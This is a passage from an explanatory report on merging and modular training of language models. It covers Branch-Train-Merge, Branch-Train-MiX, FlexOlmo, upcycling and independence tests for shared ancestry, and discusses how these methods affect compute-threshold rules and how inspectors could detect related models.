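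On other tasks the merged models did much worse. The original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of questions correctly on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Plain averaging reduced this to 35.5%, and alignment raised it to 64.4%. On ARC-Easy, another science test, the scores were 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%. Alignment takes only about a day on four graphics cards for the largest models, and Li and Shen think more alignment might help. So far, though, the merged model is worse than a parent, so the second parent's compute has added nothing useful.

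Li and Shen's method also needs parents with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokens. *Transport and Merge* (2026) drops the requirement for matching architectures. It uses a small set of example texts to work out which parts of two models correspond, then transfers weights from a large general model into a smaller one, such as a model for a language with little training data. The smaller model improves, and light training afterwards improves it further. This is closer to distillation than to adding two large training runs together.

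Ainsworth and colleagues note that a failed alignment doesn't prove that no good one exists, because there are far too many possible orders to search them all. Better methods may remove the need for a common ancestor, but for now, large language models need one to be averaged without losing much capability.

### Testing for common descent

The shared neuron order that makes sibling models easy to average can also be used to detect that they are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares a feed-forward layer in one model with the same layer in another. The test pairs up the neurons one to one so that the partners' weights are as similar as possible. In related models, neuron 1 tends to pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, whereas in models with independent starts the pairing is random. A rank correlation measures how well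 the original order has survived and gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

They tried this on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had p-values below 10^−307. The signature was still detectable in Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, after 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself received.

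An inspector can easily limit false alarms by lowering the test's cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.01, about 1% of unrelated pairs will look related, so comparing every pair among a thousand unrelated models (499,500 pairs) would produce about 5,000 false alarms. At a cutoff of one in a billion, there would almost certainly be none, and the test would still have caught all 69 related pairs. The guarantee on the false alarm rate requires only one of the two models to have been trained in a standard way, so an inspector with a trusted reference model does not need to trust the other developer.

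But the guarantee doesn't protect against missed relatives. Someone could shuffle a model's neurons after training, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but defeats the basic test. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many modern transformers, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, which must stay together when neurons are shuffled. The second test matches the two models' neurons using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It again found all the related pairs of models, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual feed-forward layers from scratch. Its p-values are not exact, although they behaved correctly on the 141 unrelated pairs.

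Similar training doesn't by itself produce a match. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points, up to 18 billion tokens. None of the tests gave strong evidence that the models were related, although the second test's p-value at the last point was 0.027, which would have counted as a match under the common cutoff of 0.05.

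An inspector needs the full weights of both models, and the second test also involves running text through them. This is simple for open-weight models, but for private ones it requires legal access or the developer's cooperation. Other researchers have developed tests that need only a model's outputs, but these offer weaker statistical guarantees. The inspector doesn't need the ancestor, since two siblings are enough to show that one existed. But Zhu and colleagues can't tell siblings from a parent and its child.

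### From kinship to coordination

An inspector might find two models, each trained with slightly less compute than a treaty allows, that the test shows are related. This would not prove that their developers worked together, because thousands of unconnected developers start from the same few open-weight models. The 69 related pairs in the experiment arose this way, as companies and nonprofits built on public models, and an inspector who treated relatedness as proof of a joint plan would have wrongly accused many of them.

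How strongly a shared ancestor suggests secret coordination depends on which ancestor it is, because unconnected developers would share some ancestors far more often than others. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an inspector first puts the chance of coordination at 1 in 1,000, and that coordinated developers' models would always share the ancestor in question. If half of all unconnected pairs would share it too, finding it raises the chance only to about 1 in 500. If only 1 in 1,000 unconnected pairs would share it, the chance rises to about one half.

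An unpublished ancestor is much stronger evidence, because if two models are related to each other but to no known public model, their developers probably had access to the same private weights. The inspector would still have to rule out innocent explanations. One developer may have licensed a model from the other, or both may have used a leaked model, such as Mistral's Miqu-70B, which Zhu and colleagues linked to Llama 2. Two developers might even have run the same public training code with its default random seed, and so started from identical random weights without exchanging anything.

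The loss barrier could help with this last possibility. Frankle and colleagues could not successfully average networks that shared only their random starting weights. If the same holds for language models, and the two suspect models average well, they probably shared some training too. An inspector who has the weights can quickly average them and measure the loss.

Showing that two developers planned to work together would take evidence from outside the weights. If they had divided up the training data, agreed on formats and schedules, or exchanged checkpoints, it would be hard to argue that they worked independently. A model merged from both of theirs would show that someone had combined them, but if the parent models were public, a third party could have done it. A public ancestor doesn't rule out coordination either, since developers who are working together can start from a public model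 as easily as those who aren't.

Intent may not matter for counting compute, and it doesn't under the EU's guidelines. An inspector can use the test to check what developers declare about a model's lineage and to find a shared ancestor whose compute a simple sum would count twice. The test doesn't show how much training the parents shared, so the inspector still needs the ancestor's training records to correct the total.

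## Branch-Train-Merge: experts trained apart from a common seed

Developers normally train a large language model on many chips at once. Each chip computes weight adjustments from its own share of the data, and after every step the chips combine their adjustments so they all hold the same weights. This synchronization requires fast connections between the chips. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran the first prominent language-model experiment designed to do most of the training without this synchronization. They started several models from a shared ancestor, trained them separately, and compared the combination with a single model trained with the same total compute.

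### Seed, branch, train, merge

The researchers first train one seed model on a mixture of text. They then copy it once for each subject area, or domain, and train each copy only on text from its own domain, with no communication between the copies. Each trained copy is called an expert, and it is a complete language model rather than one of the parallel layers inside a mixture-of-experts model. The "merge" step only adds the new expert to the collection. To cover more domains later, the researchers can branch again from a weighted average of the existing experts.

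In the main experiments, Li and colleagues covered eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, and four model sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used half of the compute to train the seed and split the other half equally among the eight experts, so each expert's separate training took one-sixteenth of the total.

### Two ways to use the experts

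One way is to run the experts as an ensemble and average their predictions:

p(next token | text) = Σ_j p(next token | text, D = j) × p(D = j | text)

D is the domain, and the first factor is expert j's prediction. The second factor, the domain posterior, is the estimated probability that the text comes from domain j. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(D = j | text) = p(text | D = j) × p(D = j) / Σ_i p(text | D = i) × p(D = i)

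The ensemble gives more weight to experts that have better predicted the text so far. Suppose there are only two experts, one legal and one medical, that start with equal weight, and the text so far is four times as probable under the legal expert. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the legal expert gives "plaintiff" a 10% chance of coming next and the medical expert gives it 1%, the ensemble gives it 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.

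Li and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities, p(D = j), using 100 extra passages from whichever domain they were testing. This gave the ensemble some help that the single model didn't have.

The other way is to average the experts' weights. The researchers tried a plain mean and a mean weighted by the domain posterior. The posterior depends on the domain being tested, so the weighted mean gives a different model for each domain.

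### Results at equal compute

The table gives average perplexity on the eight training domains, where lower is better. Every row used the same total training compute.

| | 125M | 350M | 750M | 1.3B | Models run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model trained on everything | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 1 |
| Plain mean of the experts | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 1 |
| Best-matching expert alone | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 1 |
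| Mean weighted for the domain | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 1 |
| Ensemble of eight | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 8 |

The ensemble's perplexity was 8 to 14% lower than the single model's. It also did better on eight domains none of the experts had trained on, with a perplexity of 16.3 against the single model's 18.4 at the largest size. However, the ensemble took about eight times as much compute to run.

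The weighted mean takes no more compute to run than the single model and, at the largest size, had about 6% lower perplexity. Half of that improvement came from picking the right expert. The plain mean is the only merged model in the table that stays the same across domains, so it is the only one that could be released as one general-purpose set of weights, and it did worse than the single model at every size.

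Li and colleagues also trained DEMix, an earlier design in which only the feed-forward layers specialise by domain and the chips synchronise all the other weights. Across all 16 domains, DEMix achieved 40 to 70% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving each domain its own parameters, which doesn't require separate training.

Separate training used the hardware more efficiently. At 1.3 billion parameters, the experts completed a third more steps per second than the single model, and the researchers never needed more than 16 GPUs at a time to train them, although the seed phase still used 128.

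### What the seed and the domains contribute

To test whether the experts needed separate domains, Li and colleagues shuffled the eight domains together, split the text at random into eight parts, and trained an expert on each. At 1.3 billion parameters, this ensemble had a perplexity of 18.9 across all 16 domains, compared with 16.3 for the single model and 14.6 for the domain experts. Li and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so combining them corrects little. Each random expert had also received only 56% of the total compute, counting the seed. Splitting up a training run therefore helps only if the experts learn different things.

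The ensemble worked well when the seed phase used 20 to 80% of the compute, and even 10% gave strong results. Without a seed phase, the largest ensemble still beat the single model but did worse on new domains than an ensemble with a seed. The choice of the seed's training data mattered surprisingly little. At 125 million parameters, experts branched from a model trained only on JavaScript code reached an overall perplexity of 22.0, against 22.7 for the single model.

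Averaging depended much more on the seed phase. Starting from identical random weights was not enough, as with Frankle and colleagues' image networks, and without a seed phase the averaged models had perplexities in the thousands. Averaging worked best when the seed phase used about 60 to 70% of the compute, though 40% was enough for the 350-million-parameter models on new domains.

The larger the seed, the less separate training can change how a compute threshold applies. If the seed takes 60 to 70% of the total compute and eight experts split the rest evenly, each expert's training history includes 65 to 74% of the total. Averaging the experts therefore produces a model with at most about one and a half times the compute of any one of them. With a 10% seed, each expert's share is only 21%, but the method that works in that case is an ensemble, which has no single set of weights.

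### The 64-domain run and the 2.5-times figure

In the paper's best-known result, which comes from a larger run, Li and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter expert on each of 64 domains, for 22.4 billion parameters in total. They added the experts in four rounds, starting each new expert from a weighted average of the earlier ones. The ensemble roughly matched the perplexity of a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all 64 domains. Training the experts took 2,565 GPU-hours, compared with 6,144 for the single model. The paper gives this as 2.5 times as much compute, though the ratio is closer to 2.4.

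The saving in FLOP is probably smaller than this saving in hours, because chips use up hours without performing operations while they wait for data from other chips. The comparison also favoured the experts because the single model got worse at each domain as Li and colleagues added more domains. A larger model, or a mixture-of-experts like those that many leading developers now train, would probably have declined less.

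The figure is for the ensemble. Using the eight most relevant experts for a given text worked almost as well as using all 64 and takes much less compute to run. Averaging all 64 experts, weighted for the domain, beat using the best expert alone, but an ensemble of two experts was usually better than the average.

The run was also very small by current standards. The researchers used Nvidia V100 chips, which perform at most about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so even the single model took less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, under a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold. They measured only perplexity, so the result is very little evidence of whether separately trained experts could together solve a long reasoning problem or carry out a task as an agent.

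Counting shared training repeatedly would inflate this run's total far more than Command A's. If a regulator added up every parent's full compute each time models were averaged, including parents with tiny weights in the average, the 64 experts would total about 31 million GPU-hours, some 12,000 times what the run used.

### Finding the domains automatically

Branch-Train-Merge needs labels that say where each document came from, and most text collected from the web has none. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, replaced the labels with clustering. A program groups documents that use similar words into clusters of equal size, and the researchers train a copy of OPT, a public model from Meta, on each cluster. When the ensemble runs, an expert's weight depends on the distance d_j between the current text and the centre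 of its cluster:

weight_j ∝ exp(−d_j² / T)

T controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest experts. The weights can change with every token, so averaging the experts into one model is impractical, and this version uses only the ensemble.

With FLOP held equal, training a separate expert on each cluster of text always gave lower perplexity than training one model on all of it, except when the clusters were random, which again did worse than a single model. With 168 billion training tokens, 16 clusters worked best, because with more clusters each expert had too little data.

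In the main comparison, an ensemble of 16 experts with 1.3 billion parameters each, using four at a time, matched the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter model while using 29% of its FLOP. Both totals include OPT's original pre-training. But in the classification tests, the larger model had trained on only 20 billion tokens of the web text, while the experts had trained on 168 billion. Most of the larger model's compute had gone into OPT's pre-training on other text, so the comparison overstates how much compute splitting the training saves.

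Lower perplexity didn't always mean higher accuracy. On six classification tasks, a single 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% accuracy. The nearest expert alone, which takes the same compute to run, averaged 65.4% despite its lower perplexity. Four experts together averaged 68.8% and all 16 averaged 69.9%, compared with 69.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Talk*, did not use a shared seed. They trained very small models to sort the text, then trained up to 32 experts independently and used one expert for each passage. With 32 experts of 335 million parameters each, they reached a perplexity of 9.07, compared with 9.11 for a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training took 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the experts and 2.2 × 10^21 for the single model. At this scale, separate training used compute nearly as efficiently as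 training a single model, at least as measured by perplexity.

Their larger result is harder to interpret. With 32 experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, perplexity was almost 18% lower than with a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, but accuracy rose by only one to three percentage points on four of five benchmarks. The single model was also a poor use of the training compute, about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. By the rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, that much compute would be better spent on a model with around 11 billion parameters. Filippova and colleagues kept the single model small so that running it would take the same compute as running one expert. For a compute threshold, the better comparison is with the most capable model that the same training compute could produce.

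The experts don't have to match in size or length of training either. *HDEE* (2025) varied both, and according to *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), the unequal ensembles almost always had lower perplexity than equal ones.

### Using averages to predict joint training

Choosing training data takes a lot of compute, because a developer may have to train a new model to test each combination. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) asked whether averaged models could be used in place of these new models. They trained separate copies of a 130-million-parameter seed model on different portions of academic papers and Wikipedia, for a billion tokens each. They then averaged two or three copies at a time and compared each average with a model trained on the same portions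 combined.

On text from outside the training domains, the two sets of perplexities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. Averages of the small models also predicted which data would suit 1.1-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.93. Na and colleagues estimate that comparing all 231 pairs of academic fields would take 640 GPU-hours by averaging and 2,688 by training a model on each pair.

This is useful for choosing data, but a high correlation doesn't mean the averages are as good as the jointly trained models. If three jointly trained models had perplexities of 10, 12 and 14, and the matching averages had 15, 17 and 19, the correlation would be perfect even though every average was much worse. The models had shared 42 billion tokens of seed training and received at most 27 billion more. Na and colleagues leave open how much separate training models can receive before their average stops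 being a good predictor.

### Tests on newer models

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, tested Branch-Train-Merge on a much larger model while developing a way to turn separate experts into one mixture-of-experts. Their seed model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. They trained copies of it on mathematics, code and educational text, for 50 billion tokens each. They then combined the copies in several ways and compared the results with a mixture-of-experts trained jointly on all the data using the same number of FLOP.

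| | Average score | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Plain mean | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Mean reweighted for each question | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Joint mixture-of-experts, same FLOP | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |

The ensemble achieved about two-thirds of the jointly trained model's improvement over the seed, and the plain mean achieved less than a third. Both means had a lower average score than the maths expert alone.

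The ensemble kept almost all of the code expert's ability but lost most of the maths expert's. It weights experts by how well they predict the wording of a question, and the expert that best predicts a word problem may not be the one that can solve it. The maths skill was still available, since the score rose to 41.5 when Shi and colleagues had another language model read each question and choose an expert. A small advantage in perplexity can thus come with a large loss in reasoning.

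*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported a more favourable result in a smaller test. It trained three copies of a 410-million-parameter model separately on code, science and fiction, then combined their predictions with a small trained router. The combination had a loss of 2.218, slightly better than the 2.229 of a single model trained on all the data with matched compute. Plain averaging gave 2.486, worse than the best single expert at 2.404. However, the combination runs all three models for every token, and a jointly trained model with 1.4 billion parameters did better.

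Averaging can also fail when the parents differ in how they answer rather than in subject. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) started from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and trained one branch to reason at length and another to answer briefly. The averaged model behaved nearly the same in both modes. Training on a mixture of both kinds of answer kept the modes distinct.

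## Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo: assembling a mixture-of-experts

Assembling separately trained experts into a mixture-of-experts gives a single network that still contains most of each expert's weights unchanged. An ensemble also keeps the experts' skills but remains a collection of models, while averaging gives a single model in which the experts are no longer distinct. If separate training can replace part of a large run, it is more likely to do so through a mixture-of-experts than through averaging.

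### Joining the layers

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) begins like Branch-Train-Merge, by copying a seed model and training each copy on its own domain. The seed was Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens. One copy was trained on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code, and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. The unchanged seed served as a fourth, general expert.

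To join the four models, the researchers put their feed-forward layers side by side in each block. They averaged all the other weights, including attention, on the assumption that these specialise less by domain. Each block then computes, for a token represented by the list of numbers x,

output = Σ_i g_i(x) × FF_i(x)

FF_i is expert i's feed-forward layer and g_i is its share, which the router sets to zero for all but the two highest-scoring experts. If code scores 2, mathematics scores 1 and the others score less, the shares are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 for code and 0.27 for mathematics, and the block skips the other two experts' layers. Unlike an ensemble, which weights whole models, the router can select different experts for each block and each token.

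The researchers then trained the assembled model on a mixture of all the domains for another 80 billion tokens, to train the new router and adapt the averaged attention to these feed-forward layers. This phase took 23% of the compute used after the seed model was trained. It included a penalty for using the experts unevenly, because without one the router almost stopped sending tokens to the code expert.

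### Branch-Train-MiX at similar compute

The table compares average scores on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning. The FLOP figures are estimates from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P, the number of parameters used per token, is 6.7 billion for an ordinary model and 11.1 billion for a mixture-of-experts that uses two experts at a time.

| | Tokens after the seed | FLOP after the seed | Average score |
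|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (seed) | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 453 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 43.4 |
| One ordinary model, same data | 533 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 44.5 |
| Upcycled mixture-of-experts | 252 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 533 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 47.9 |

Sukhbaatar and colleagues matched the ordinary model to theirs by data, not compute, but by this estimate the ordinary model took only about 9% fewer operations to train. Branch-Train-MiX scored 3.4 points higher, but it also had 19.7 billion parameters in total, almost three times as many, and took about two-thirds more compute to run. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

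The upcycled model nearly matched Branch-Train-MiX, scoring 0.6 points lower. It has the same size and shape, but its four experts began as identical copies of the seed and trained together throughout. The Branch-Train-MiX paper calls this comparison compute-matched because the two models took similar chip time, 926 GPU-days for Branch-Train-MiX and 1,007 for upcycling. In FLOP, however, Branch-Train-MiX used about 40% more. Separate training made better use of the chips, but it had no clear advantage under a compute threshold, which counts operations.

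Even the small difference in score may come from the data rather than the method. Another upcycled model, trained on all 533 billion tokens, scored 46.3, which is lower than the score of the one trained on less than half as many tokens from a more even mixture. The choice of data evidently mattered at least as much as the point at which the experts were joined.

### FlexOlmo: coordinating before training

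A joint phase like this one needs everyone's data in one place, but some owners, such as hospitals and publishers, may be unable to share theirs. Shi and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, designed FlexOlmo (July 2025) to remove that requirement by making the experts compatible before anyone combines them.

Every data owner starts from the same public model and adds a second copy of the feed-forward layer to each block. The owner trains only this copy and its part of the router, and freezes the original layer, the attention weights and everything else from the public model. Each expert therefore learns to work alongside the same frozen public layer. The experts can be joined without averaging because their attention weights remain identical.

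The router is also assembled from separately trained parts, by stacking one row of weights from each expert. The expert's owner first sets the row by averaging numerical summaries of 1,000 documents, then trains it with the expert. During training, each row competes only with the public model's row, so the researchers add a correction that slightly lowers the private experts' scores. Owners can also select public documents that resemble their private data, and the combined router can then be trained on them. The main model's router was trained this way for 5 billion tokens.

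The frozen partner makes the most difference. When Shi and colleagues assembled experts trained without it and did no further training, the average score was 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9. With experts trained alongside the frozen partner, it was 46.7. Two developers who had only started from the same model would therefore have much less success with this method than two who had agreed on the procedure.

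### FlexOlmo against joint training

In the main comparison, a 24-task test, the Branch-Train-Merge ensemble with experts in mathematics, code and educational text scored below a jointly trained mixture-of-experts.

| | Average | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX, joint phase on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo, no training after joining | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
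| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same FLOP | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the FLOP | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo scored 10% higher than the ensemble, the best of the earlier merging methods. The comparison is unfair to Branch-Train-MiX, whose joint training phase normally uses all the experts' data but here could use only public text.

FlexOlmo also beat joint training by 1.5 points with the same compute. Training all the experts together takes about twice as many operations per token, so the jointly trained model was trained on only half the data. With all the data and twice the compute, it clearly beat FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo's lead at equal compute is small for a test with 100 questions per subtask, and it was worse at code. Still, the result is good evidence that separate training wasted little compute.

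The full model adds experts in news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token, with four of its eight experts active. On 31 tasks it averaged 52.4, against 47.6 for an ensemble and 42.4 for the public model. This larger version had no jointly trained model for comparison. The paper reports a 41% average improvement over the public model, but the averages in its tables rose by 30% in the smaller test and 24% in the larger.

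Shi and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger base, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They used 150 billion more tokens to train a public expert, a mathematics expert and a code expert. The assembled model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model the institute had trained from the same checkpoint with an equal training budget. The assembled model took 2.5 times as much compute to run.

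### Stitching whole models together

Branch-Train-Stitch (*BTS*; Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the attention layers intact. The seed and all the experts run in parallel, and small "stitch layers" at four depths pass information between them. One kind of stitch layer mixes the experts' intermediate results into the seed's, and the other passes the seed's results back to the experts. Only the stitch layers are trained after the models are joined.

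The seed model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Three copies were then trained for 200 billion tokens each, one on code, one on mathematics and one on non-English text. The joined model had 11 billion parameters, including 264 million in the stitch layers, which were trained for 15 billion tokens. It averaged 28.1 on eight tests, compared with 27.4 for Branch-Train-MiX with every expert active, 26.9 for an ensemble and 25.7 for a plain average. These scores are close together, and the method runs every parent model for every token. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the joined model with one trained jointly on all the experts' data.

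They tested whether joining two models could produce a skill that neither had. They stitched a Russian-language expert to a mathematics expert, trained the connections on 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics, and tested the combined model on mathematics problems in Russian. It answered 16.0% correctly, against 9.6% for the Russian expert and 10.8% for the mathematics expert. However, the seed model reached 14.0% after training on the same Russian mathematics, a difference of five questions on the 250-question test. Without the Russian mathematics data, none of the merging methods did well.

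### Calculating the router

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (March 2026) describes a method, DUME, that assembles a model much as Branch-Train-MiX does but replaces the joint phase with a single calculation. A program passes sample texts from each domain through the model and records the numbers that reach each router. It then solves for the router weights W that best predict which domain each token came from:

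W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X holds the numbers for one token, and the matching row of Y has a one for that token's domain and zeros elsewhere. The term λI, a small constant on the diagonal, keeps the solution stable. This is ridge regression, a standard statistical method with an exact solution, so it needs no training steps. In one experiment, 20 sample texts worked almost as well as 820.

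With four fine-tuned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the assembled model averaged 104% of the experts' scores on their own tasks, compared with 87.6% for Branch-Train-MiX and 81.1% for plain averaging. The 104% average is misleading because the mathematics expert was overfitted and easy to beat. The assembled model scored 130% on mathematics and averaged about 95% on the other three domains. With four 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the assembled model averaged 96.8%.

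These experts were ordinary fine-tunes, trained without FlexOlmo's frozen partner, so advance coordination isn't always necessary. But they shared a base model, and the method requires all experts to have the same architecture. It has not yet been tested on experts trained separately for hundreds of billions of tokens, as those in Branch-Train-MiX were.

### Adding later stages of training

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended modular training to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The mathematics and code experts each had additional pre-training on up to 50 billion tokens, then instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning.

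FlexOlmo's recipe needed changes. With the shared layers frozen, reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress, and the tool-use expert couldn't learn the new tokens that mark tool calls. The researchers therefore unfroze more of the shared layers at each stage and averaged those layers when joining the experts. They then trained only the router, on 5% of the instruction-tuning data.

| | Average score |
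|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 |
| Plain average of experts with additional pre-training | 6.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 |
| One model retrained on all domains, without additional pre-training | 47.8 |
| Assembled experts | 49.1 |
| One model retrained on all domains, with additional pre-training | 50.5 |

The retrained models were ordinary 7-billion-parameter models. The assembled model had five feed-forward layers per block and needed at least four of them active to do well; with two active, its score fell to 38.8. Joint retraining therefore gave a slightly better result in a much smaller model, with a large lead in code (59.6 to 49.9). The comparison doesn't equalise compute, but the assembled model's extra size should have helped it.

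Assembling the model from separate experts let Morrison and colleagues replace one expert without retraining the others. Swapping in a better code expert raised the joined model's code score by 16.5 points and changed its other scores by less than two points.

### How much of the parents' compute survives

An averaged model is no larger than one parent. Branch-Train-MiX keeps 19.7 billion of its four parents' combined 27 billion parameters, FlexOlmo keeps every expert layer that its data owners trained, and Branch-Train-Stitch keeps all its parents' parameters. Judging by the scores, keeping more parameters appears to preserve more of what the parents learned. The difference was largest for the experts of Morrison and colleagues, which were nearly useless when averaged.

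A mixture-of-experts can also benefit when its experts diverge during training, although divergence tends to ruin an average of their weights. Kumaresan found in six small experiments that the more the experts had improved on the seed model in their own domains, the more their combination outperformed the best of them. But the improvement over the best expert peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps of separate training. After 20,000 steps it had fallen to 14.7%, or to 17.0% if the early layers stayed frozen.

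However, the number of parameters kept is a poor measure of the compute kept. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six of FlexOlmo's experts after training. It approximated each expert's task vector, its difference from the public model, as the product of two thin grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while two grids of 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096 have about half a million in total. The compressed model had 10.75 billion parameters, down from 33.27 billion, and its average score was 47.18, up from 45.46.

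Some of that gain comes from choosing the compression levels on the same benchmarks that produced the scores. Even so, a model can lose two-thirds of its parameters and keep the effect of its parents' training. The mathematics expert was the exception, and reasoning tests generally needed wider grids than knowledge tests. An inspector who estimated the parents' compute from the size of the assembled model would have badly underestimated it in this case.

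In all these cases, the separate training was added to a much larger shared run. The longest separate run was about a tenth as long as the seed model's training in Branch-Train-MiX, a twentieth in FlexOlmo, and just over a hundredth in Branch-Train-Stitch. These results show that developers can do the last part of training separately with little loss of capability. Nobody has shown the same for models trained separately for most of their compute.

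### The joint phase as a training run

The joint phase of an assembled model, where there is one, is indisputably a training run. Someone loads all the experts onto one set of chips and adjusts weights by ordinary training, which leaves logs and takes measurable chip time. The table shows how large this phase was in each experiment. For the methods that froze most of the weights, the estimates use four operations per parameter instead of six, because the computer doesn't calculate adjustments for frozen weights.

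| | Separate training per expert, tokens | Weights trained after joining | Joint phase, tokens | Joint phase, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX, main model | 42 to 210 billion | All | 80 billion | 5 × 10^21 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, shortest test | 42 to 210 billion | All | 10 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Branch-Train-Stitch | 200 billion | Stitch layers | 15 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 50 billion | Router | 5 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
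| FlexOlmo, untuned | 50 billion | None | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the joint phase of Branch-Train-MiX from 80 to 10 billion tokens lowered the average score on five tests from 37.3 to 34.6. In the 10-billion-token version, freezing the experts' feed-forward layers made almost no difference, which suggests the joint phase mainly fits the router and the averaged layers together and adds little new knowledge. FlexOlmo lost only 1.1 points without router tuning.

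A rule that counted only the joint phase would therefore miss most of the compute used to train these models. For Branch-Train-MiX, the seed's pre-training took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting each training run once, the total is roughly 10^23 FLOP, about twenty times the joint phase. Adding up the four parents' full totals would count the seed's pre-training four times and give about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

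The joint phase could still alert a regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose four developers each added 5 × 10^23 FLOP to a shared ancestor and then assembled their models. If the ratio of joint training to expert training matched that of the main Branch-Train-MiX model, the joint phase would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At the ratio in the shortest test, it would take about 7 × 10^22. Either would need approval, and the regulator could then ask where the starting weights came from. An untuned FlexOlmo has no joint phase, so it would not prompt this review. Its developers can also add or remove an expert by editing the model's files. Shi and colleagues did this when they dropped the news expert, and they saw little change outside news writing. Each such edit would change the amount of compute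 behind the model without any new training.

DUME's calculation is harder to classify. Fitting router weights to labelled data is learning in the statistical sense, but it involves no sequence of training steps, so whether it counts as a training run depends on how the rule defines one. Passing a million tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, far below any threshold.

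## Upcycling: growing a trained model into a larger one

Upcycling builds a mixture-of-experts model from copies of a single parent model's layers, whereas Branch-Train-MiX joins experts that have already trained on different subjects. How much the new model gains from the parent's training depends on how long both models train.

### Identical copies that drift apart

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling*, using Google's T5 language models and several image models. They replaced half of a trained model's feed-forward layers with sets of experts, usually 32 copies of the original layer. They carried over all other weights, including the attention layers, gave each new router random weights, and resumed training with the original settings. At first it hardly matters which expert a token goes to, but each copy learns only from the tokens it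 receives, so the copies gradually specialise. Adding a little random noise to the copies had almost no effect, and adding a lot hurt performance.

They measured the extra training as a share of the parent's training time. Raising one image model's accuracy by a percentage point took 13% extra training after upcycling, compared with 58% when they kept training the original. Two upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their ordinary counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after 46% and 55% extra training.

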